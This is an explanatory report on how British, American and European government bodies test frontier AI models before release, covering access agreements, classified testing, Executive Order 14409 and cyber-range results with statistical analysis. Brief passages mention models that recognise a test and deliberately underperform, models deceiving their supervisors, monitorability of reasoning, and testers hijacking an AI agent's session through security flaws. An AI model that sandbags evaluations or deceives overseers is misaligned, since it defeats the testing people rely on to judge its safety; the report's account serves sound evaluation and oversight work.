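# Government as a Trusted Partner in Evaluating AI Models, and Who Checks the Evaluators

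## What it means for a government to be a trusted partner in testing AI

Several governments now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often before release. In the United Kingdom and the United States the testing is voluntary. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind gives a small public body access to an unreleased model. Specialists there run evaluations, which test what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They might check whether it gives a novice real help with a chemical weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network unaided. The results go to the company and the government. The company then decides whether to release the model, and the public body cannot block the release.

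A government evaluator is a trusted partner when a company voluntarily gives it an unreleased product and confidential information about how that product works. The company hopes to hear about dangerous flaws while it can still fix them, and to be able to say that someone outside the company has examined the product. The government gets advance notice of new products. In May 2026 the US evaluator announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* lists their purposes as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding in government of what AI can do. By then the evaluator had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

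### The British and American evaluators

The British body began in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, a start-up team inside government, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, Markson writes in *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*. The Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology turned it into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute*, while governments met at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. It took the name AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI, and remains a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

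The American body has had three names. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the department established it the following February, Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser there, said on a podcast (Frazier, Knight and Patja (2025), *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its main role stayed "more or less the same", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. On 29 September 2026 an executive order directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according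 to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The body then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn.

### What a government brings, and what it lacks

A government can contribute secret knowledge above all. To judge whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator needs a risk model, which sets out the steps from a model's capability to real harm. A would-be attacker with a recipe for a toxin may still fail to buy the ingredients or keep the product stable. A model adds far more danger if it helps with the step where people usually fail than if it helps only with steps that were already easy. Identifying that step often requires sensitive information about weapons and the people trying to get them, much of which intelligence and defence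 agencies hold. When Microsoft signed agreements with both evaluators, it described this expertise in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* as "uniquely held" by such institutions and the agencies they work with. Microsoft has an interest in praising its new partners, but the claim is plausible because a company cannot lawfully collect most of this information.

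A public evaluator also has no model of its own to sell. The British government stressed this when it launched AISI, promising in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that AI developers would not be "marking their own homework". That is a fair point, but a government can still have a stake in the results because it may want its domestic industry to win. When Lutnick renamed the US center, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", two aims that can conflict.

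Knight gave a more practical reason for public testing. Universities and independent researchers do careful work, she argued, but unlike a government, many cannot afford the computing power needed to test large models thoroughly.

On the other side of the ledger, the evaluator does not have the model. Nor does it have the model's internals, the record of how the company trained it, or the engineers who know its habits. AISI set out what it needed from companies in 2024, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It asked for:

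- a "helpful only" version of the model, one that the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for the public
- the ability to switch safeguards on and off
- the means to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it a little further on a chosen subject
- regular technical discussions with the company's own testers, including sight of their results.

If a model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, the tester learns how the model's safeguards responded but not whether it could have given a dangerous answer without them. Somebody may later find a way around the refusal, so evaluators have to test the model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. Only the developer can supply a version with the safeguards removed, and NIST says developers frequently do.

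Evaluators are also short of people. They recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies they test, usually cannot match those companies' pay, and may not have enough staff to build all their own tests. Scale AI made the US center's first chemistry benchmark, a set of 600 questions called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the work was divided: the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed the capacity to write a good test. This is Scale's account, but it fits the general pattern.

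### How AISI described the role in 2024

AISI's 2024 paper is an early attempt by a government evaluator to explain its purpose, and it is now best read as history. It gave several reasons for having outsiders test models. They could check companies' claims about their products, help developers improve those products by "acting as a constructive partner", advance the science of testing, and keep governments informed. State bodies could also draw on national security knowledge.

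AISI also did not want its evaluations to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a given system is safe, because it considered the science "too nascent" for that. When a model passed its tests, the institute claimed only that the model had passed them.

The list includes both independence and constructive partnership, which can conflict. An independent checker is credible because it owes the company nothing. Constructive partnership is useful because the tester talks to the company's engineers every week, sees their drafts and helps them fix the problems it finds. AISI presented these as complementary benefits, and often they will be, because a tester who understands the system finds more. But a tester who has spent a month helping to repair a safeguard is less independent when judging whether it works.

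### Two meanings of "trusted partner"

American policy uses the same phrase differently. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to show the government certain models with advanced cyber capabilities before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Under the order, developers and the government choose those partners together. Its stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

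The order does not define "trusted partner". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, interprets the term as covering organisations beyond the federal agencies, and the context supports that reading. Elsewhere the order mentions getting cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which suggests who might qualify. The word "other" hints that the drafters considered the government a trusted partner too, but a single adjective is weak evidence, and the order does not develop the idea.

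It is clearer to call the outsiders early-access organisations and to keep "trusted partner" for the government evaluator. An early-access organisation gets the model in order to use it, for instance to find and patch holes in its own software before attackers have the same tool. Nobody relies on it to judge whether the model is safe. An organisation seeking early access, such as a bank, also comes under scrutiny itself. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, warns in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* that the government may ask companies seeking this status for sensitive information and continuing collaboration in return.

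### Partner, regulator, customer and auditor

"Partner" is a vague word, and governments also deal with AI companies in several other roles. The roles differ in the power they give a government over a company, especially when the company would rather not cooperate.

| Role | How it gets to examine a model | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | The company agrees to give access | Tell the company, advise ministers, publish if the terms allow |
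| Regulator | A law entitles it to information | Require changes or impose penalties, within its legal powers |
| Customer | The company wants the sale | Refuse to buy, or buy on conditions |
| Auditor | A law, a contract or an agreement opens the records | Report whether the company meets a stated standard |

AISI and the US center belong in the top row. Evidence before the UK Parliament described AISI as "not a regulator itself" and said it would not determine government regulation. Executive Order 14409 says its testing provisions may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing of new models. Knight counted about ten government AI institutes in 2025 and named only the European Union's AI Office as a regulatory body. South Korea was moving towards a mixed design, in which its institute would evaluate models under a new law but leave enforcement to others.

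*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) contrasts government AI testing with the work of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. Anyone can buy a finished car and crash it, but only the developer can supply an unreleased AI model, so a government partner that annoys the developer risks having nothing to test next time. A regulator with a legal right of access faces much less of that risk, or none.

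A government has some power over AI companies as a customer, but that power is limited. According to NIST, the US center has an agreement to support evaluations during procurement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies. A company could lose a government contract over a poor result, but the result would not stop it from selling the model elsewhere.

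An auditor needs a standard to audit against, which is why AISI's refusal to certify matters. Financial auditors can say that accounts comply with the rules because the rules exist. Crowell & Moring report that six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 that included audits and third-party evaluations. Agreeing to an audit, however, does not settle what counts as passing it. A government evaluator that reports a model's score on a set of hacking tasks gives readers useful information, but it has not audited the company.

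One government can occupy several of these rows at once, through different offices or the same one. A company deciding how much to reveal to a partner will want to know whether the information will reach the people who buy from the company and might one day regulate it.

### Whose trust the evaluator needs

With so little formal power, an evaluator depends on being trusted, and by people who want different things from it.

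Companies need to know that a government evaluator will keep their secrets, which can include unreleased models that competitors would want and ways to defeat safeguards that criminals could use. In 2024 AISI said it divided its staff into groups with different levels of access, kept a named list for each group, and gave a code name to each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise. Hiring has probably helped too. A 2026 opinion piece published by CEPA, a think tank, credited AISI's recruitment from Google DeepMind and other laboratories with building companies' confidence in AISI, though the writer held a Google-funded fellowship. The evaluator also needs to keep its tests secret from the companies. A developer that logged the test questions could train its next model on them, which would make the test worthless, so AISI has sought guarantees that companies will not log what it does.

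Ministers cannot tell from a table of benchmark scores whether hospitals should patch their systems this week. They need somebody to tell them candidly, and in time to act, what a result means and how sure the evaluator is, even when the answer is unwelcome to a company they are courting. State secrecy can make it harder to be candid with developers. An evaluator that discovers a weapons-related weakness may be unable to explain it fully to the developer without revealing what the intelligence agencies know. In 2024, AISI was still working out how to handle such disclosures.

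The public needs the evaluator to be independent but has the least evidence for judging whether it is. Outsiders cannot inspect the unreleased model or the classified test, so they have to judge the evaluator by what it publishes, who funds it and who can silence it.

The American testing framework shows how a government can lose the confidence of some of these people by satisfying others. Executive Order 14409 promised developers confidentiality, protection for their intellectual property and limits on disclosure, and it classified the benchmarking process. Those terms give companies a reason to take part. But the White House finalised the resulting framework in August 2026 without releasing it, as CBS News reported that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. Parts of it may well deserve secrecy, but withholding all of it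 kept the public from seeing what developers had agreed to, or whether anything would follow if a model did badly.

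## How an unreleased model reaches government testers

OpenAI put its GPT-6 Astra model through a US government review before releasing it in September 2026. Astra was the first model the company rated "critical" for cyber capability, the highest level on its own scale. The review was voluntary, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of taking part as a matter of course, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. AISI also tested the model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on Astra's capabilities and risks, covers two AISI evaluations.

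Most of the communication between OpenAI and the testers is private, but the usual process is fairly clear. The company and the testers sign an agreement, the testers choose which risks to test, and the company gives them a version of the model. The testers report back, the company decides whether to release the model, and either or both of them may publish something about the results.

### Signing the agreement

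The agreements are voluntary for both sides. The US center signed its first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, covering joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, every major American developer had agreed to testing before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

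The center also renegotiated its partnerships from the previous administration to match instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy. Tom's Hardware describes these as the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, while Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes them as earlier deals with the three new signatories. NIST's wording allows both readings.

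The May agreements cover testing before and after release, along with joint research. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer said in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that the company expects the work to include its safeguards as well as its models. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no penalty for a company that pulls out.

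No statute establishes the center. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put it into law. Without a statute, a commerce secretary can change the center's name and mission, as Lutnick did in 2025, and companies that sign with it have to guess whether its mission will be the same a year later.

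### Choosing what to test

The evaluator mostly decides what to test. The US center concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It gets regular feedback from the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of specialists it convenes from across government, and evaluators from other agencies may also join the testing.

The arrangement lets weapons scientists who have never tested a language model work with NIST's measurement specialists, who may not know which chemistry questions would matter to someone building a weapon.

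A list built around national security can leave out other dangers. A model that gives no help with weapons might still ignore its user's instructions or deceive the people supervising it. The AISI sections in OpenAI's system card address this kind of problem. One covers alignment, roughly whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and the other covers monitorability, or how easily an overseer can catch misbehaviour from what the model writes and does.

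The company can also steer the choice of tests without meaning to. It has used the model for months and knows where the model is unexpectedly strong. If it does not share this knowledge early, the testers will probably bring the tests that suited the previous model.

### Delivering the model

The company decides when to hand over a model and which version to send. In August 2026, US officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026).

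Tests of an early version of a model may not apply to the version customers use, because developers keep training and adjusting the model until late in the process. Results from a near-final version do apply, but they arrive after the company has announced a release date and briefed its customers, when it has little time to fix serious problems. Testing both versions would be better, but it would take about twice as much work, and evaluators are short of staff.

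A commercial AI product combines a trained model with standing instructions, filters that block some questions and answers, and tools such as a web browser. The company can change any of these quickly, and the change can alter a test result. The company and the testers therefore both need a written record of exactly which combination was tested.

### Levels of access

What a tester can conclude depends heavily on how much of the system the company opens up.

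| Access | What the tester can do | What the results can support | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask questions as a customer would | That users can get a dangerous answer, if the tester gets one | Whether a model that refuses could have answered |
| Safeguards removed | Put the same questions to a version that does not refuse | An estimate of the model's own capability | Whether a more skilled tester would draw out more |
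| Reasoning visible | Read the working that the model writes before it answers | Why it succeeded or failed, and sometimes whether it noticed the test | Whether the written working reflects what really drove the answer |
| Weights or internals | Run, alter and take measurements inside a copy | How the model behaves after further training, and which version the tester has | What the measurements mean, since the science is young |

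Suppose a tester reports that a model gave no useful help with making a toxin. If the tester used the public interface, the result shows only that this tester's questions did not get past the safeguards, and someone more patient might get past them. If the model fails equally badly with its safeguards off, that is some evidence that the model itself lacks the ability. The evidence is stronger if the model still fails after the tester has trained it further on biology, because an attacker who stole the model could also train it further.

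Seeing a model's reasoning helps testers most when a result is surprising. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because the testers' software broke, or because it recognized the test and deliberately underperformed. The final answer can look the same in all three cases. Testers can often tell them apart by reading the reasoning, although a model can leave things out of it.

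A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model, so companies guard weights closely, and an evaluator that holds them has a serious duty to protect them. Holding the weights lets the evaluator test the model without the company watching. The evaluator can also compute a digital fingerprint of the file and use it later to confirm that another copy is identical.

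NIST's May announcement mentions model versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but not access to the models' reasoning or weights. It also doesn't break down the center's 40-plus evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many took place before release or how much access the center had. The center needs no permission to test models whose weights anyone can download, and it has tested such models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

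### Testing in secret

NIST says the May agreements support testing in classified environments, meaning rooms and computer networks that only people with security clearances may use. A realistic test of whether a model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon may contain secrets. Officials cannot run such a test on a company's ordinary servers, where engineers without clearance could read it. The model has to run on either a government system or an approved company system.

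Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. A developer's engineers can often quickly recognize that a strange result comes from a wrong setting, but engineers without clearance cannot look at a classified test. Methods that let each side keep its material hidden during the test may provide some help. The US center began working on such methods with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

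### Feedback, release and publication

After testing, the evaluator decides how much to tell the company. If the company receives only a score, its engineers cannot find the cause of a failure or dispute the method, but if it receives the questions, it can train on them and spoil the test. A reasonable compromise is to describe the type of failure, give a few examples and keep the rest of the test private.

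A week before release, a company can add a filter or restrict who may use the model, but it probably cannot retrain the model. The testers should then check whether the fix worked, and a tight schedule leaves little time for that.

The company makes the release decision, but officials can pressure it. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models after the White House raised worries about GPT-5.6 (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). OpenAI had no legal duty to do so.

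Test results usually become public in two ways. The company writes its own system card and chooses how to present outside testers' findings in it. The evaluator may also publish a separate account, if its agreement with the company and its political superiors allow it. If it doesn't, the public sees only the company's version. AP reported that the US center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

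### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a second route to government testing alongside the center's agreements. The order followed the discovery that Anthropic's model Mythos was extraordinarily good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Officials had considered making government approval compulsory, and an earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump called off a signing in May because he worried that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China. The version he signed made the review voluntary and limited it to 30 days, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

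The text in the Federal Register puts the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security in charge. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security acts through CISA, its civilian cyber defence agency. They must consult others, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the US center, although the center held the agreements with the companies.

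Section 3 first requires a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. The departments must also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a company learns about the results for its own model.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other senior officials. Read strictly, this provision gives the director the power to set the threshold. A later clause lets developers ask the federal government whether a particular model meets it, but doesn't name the official who answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, which is the natural way to run such a system,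 and objects to giving one official both roles.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to early-access organisations. News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which is slightly wrong. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government would get access on 1 September at the earliest. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply with the order.

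Developers and the government then choose the early-access organisations together, but the order gives no criteria for the choice and no way to settle a disagreement.

The order bars officials from using its testing section to create a compulsory system of licences, permits or clearance before release. Congress could still create one, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked during a review would need to rely on its contract or some other law.

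The law firm Ropes & Gray argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order matters more than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it sets up classified benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. This argument is persuasive, because a later administration or Congress could make an existing review compulsory far more easily than it could build one. However, the order covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, though the center's own agreements still cover that danger.

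### The unpublished August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. They finished on time, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff presented the final text to invited companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those companies accepted the arrangement but could not scan or photograph the document. Some companies now work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

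What outsiders know of the contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Their accounts, mostly given to Axios, agree on several points:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights to itself, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The text defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
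- During the review, only a limited number of government employees may use the model. It stays in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who opens it.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.

The storage rules and access logs address the companies' fear of leaks, and they would also help an investigator if a leak occurred. The sources do not make clear whether the government would hold its own copy of the weights.

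The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for an open model, because a company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter when somebody finds a danger after release, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The practical argument for the exclusion is that many leading open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer. An industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never the right tool for them. That argument does not apply to an American company that plans to publish its weights.

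A month after the meeting, the people who spoke to Axios said companies still did not know whom to contact, who would review their models or exactly which models counted. One of them said the government's definition of a frontier model was little more than telling companies they would know one when they were making it. A large developer can call the White House and ask, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that a small developer that nobody invited has to decide whether to take part in a process it has never seen.

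On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists could still find no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for early-access organisations. Three days later CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the US center, by then called CAISSI, had a role in the framework and that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

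At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed September's accord with the White House separately agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will work for the companies and do not replace government testing.

### What the European Commission can demand

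The European Union instead passed a law, the AI Act, in 2024. It places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether a company is obeying the law, if the company's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate systemic risks. These are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

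The AI Office can begin with a structured conversation about the company's own tests and safeguards. If that is not enough, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The request must state its legal basis, the reasons for it, a deadline and the possible fines. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, which helps if it lacks specialists of its own.

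The Commission can respond to an unfavourable result in ways that neither AISI nor the US center could. If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that does not comply. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to regulators, whereas the American framework has no process for public incident reports.

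The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so Article 92 gives the Commission no clear right to examine an unreleased model. The Act also does not require the Commission to test every new model. AISI and the US center have a much weaker legal position, but they may see a dangerous model weeks before the public does, when the company can still change its plans easily.

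### If the company does not cooperate

In Britain and the United States, a company can refuse testing and release its model anyway. The evaluator can then test the public version, but only with the access any other customer has. Refusing may still hurt the company's relationship with the government. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies take part in the American framework to stay in the government's "good graces".

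The government has shown that it can cause problems for a company that displeases it. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". The dispute was not about testing, but another company thinking of refusing a review would surely remember it.

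In the European Union, the Commission can fine a company that refuses its request for access to a model on the market up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in court. It can also keep a model out of Europe and lose the sales there.

Late delivery is probably the more common danger under a voluntary system, because a company can be late without meaning any harm. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have less time. No published American rule requires a company to delay its launch to make up the time. The evaluator's best protection is to record how long it had and which tests it dropped, so that nobody mistakes a three-day check for a full evaluation. The European Commission sets a deadline in its request and can fine a company that fails to provide access, though by then customers may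 already be using the model.

The hardest problem to notice is a difference between the tested and released versions. The company may send testers one version and release another after a final round of training, perhaps for good reasons. A tester using the company's interface cannot see the change and has to trust the company's label. A tester with the weights could compare their fingerprint with that of the released copy, if the company also let it examine that copy.

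An easier check needs much less access. Before release, the tester can record the model's answers to a few hundred harmless but difficult questions, then ask the public version the same questions and compare the answers. Some variation is normal because these models do not always give the same answer twice, but a large shift would be a good reason to ask what had changed. The US center's agreements already allow testing after release, so it could do this now. If the company had no good explanation, the center could withdraw its conclusions about the model, but it could not make the company take the model down. If the European Commission discovered that a company had substituted a different model, it could treat this as a failure to give access to the right one and seek a fine.

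## What government tests have found and how certain the results are

Most of what governments have published about their tests concerns hacking, and most of it comes from AISI, which says it studied more than 30 AI systems in its first two years. Hacking tests have clearer results than most others because, at the end, the model either controls the target computer or doesn't.

Results in biology and chemistry are harder to interpret. AISI gave its questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. Models have since far exceeded the human score in biology. But a high score shows only what a model knows, so AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment failed.

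### A simulated attack on a company network

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an AISI exercise that simulates an attack on a company's network. The model works alone on a practice network, known as a cyber range. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

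Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI also set shorter puzzles that each test a single hacking skill. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The simulated company was an easy target, however. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked some common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one.

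The model failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collected the public evidence, one of their arguments was that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe had followed. This argument somewhat weakens alarming predictions, but it does much less to weaken AISI's result, because AISI claimed only that the model could defeat a weakly defended network in a test.

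### What ten attempts can establish

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had finished it 3 times, but ten attempts are too few to show that the model's ability doubled.

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts might have a true success rate of 30 per cent, or chance might have pushed its score above or below its true rate. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. The exact 95 per cent interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were below 7 per cent, three or more successes would happen less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were above 65 per cent, three or fewer would be just as rare. The interval for 6 successes in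 10 runs from about 26 to 88 per cent, and the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell among the 20 attempts by chance. Of the 167,960 ways to distribute nine successes among 20 attempts, 62,120 split them between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6, so the probability, or p-value, is about 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established, so these runs alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better. AISI would need about 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to reliably detect a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

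The newer checkpoint may still have been better than the earlier version. It also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before. This is further but weak evidence of improvement, because even if the earlier version had failed all ten attempts, the same test would give a p-value of about 0.21. The average number of steps completed can also show differences that the count of complete successes misses, since a run that stops at step 30 and a run that stops at step 5 both count as failures.

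More attempts take money and time, and a model under test before release may be available for only a few days. AISI's approach was reasonable for finding out whether the model could finish the range, since one success shows that it can, but it is a poor way to measure how much one version differs from the next. Still, AISI sensibly concluded from the May results that a later version of the same model can change the estimate of what it can do.

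### Zero Energy

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two such models had solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and that its designers did not deliberately build in a route for an attacker to find.

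The Zero Energy cyber range simulates a company that does sensitive research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research network. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours per run and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

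Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The number of runs here is large enough to support a conclusion. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts, a difference this large between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would occur by chance only about once in 6,000 times.

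| Model | Range | Runs solved | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
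| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals in the table account for random variation but not for mistakes in the test. AISI set up the network incorrectly, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. The runs therefore cannot show that the models would have broken in from outside. AISI plans to correct the setting and to test separately from outside and inside the network.

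The range was easier to attack than a well-run company's network in other ways too. Its computers had automatic protection, but there were no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The models' own cyber safeguards, which would be on for an ordinary customer, were also off.

Irregular, a private testing company, reached a more cautious conclusion about the same model. In September, its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two findings can both be true, because "hardened" and "secure" have no fixed meaning and the testers used different networks. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51. That weakness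 was less likely to matter in Zero Energy, which had no security staff to evade.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was similarly cautious, saying the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security the NCSC usually sees. That judgment rests on the NCSC's knowledge of real networks, which AISI's simulation could not have supplied.

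### Weaknesses in companies' safeguards

Government testers have also examined the safeguards that companies put around their models. Showing that a safeguard has a weakness requires much less statistical support, because one successful bypass proves it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each described such work in September 2025. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI wrote that the US center had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the agent's computer session and acted as the user on other websites. The center's testers exploited the flaws with an attack that worked about half the time, although OpenAI's engineers had first thought that other protections made the flaws useless. OpenAI said it fixed them within one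 business day.

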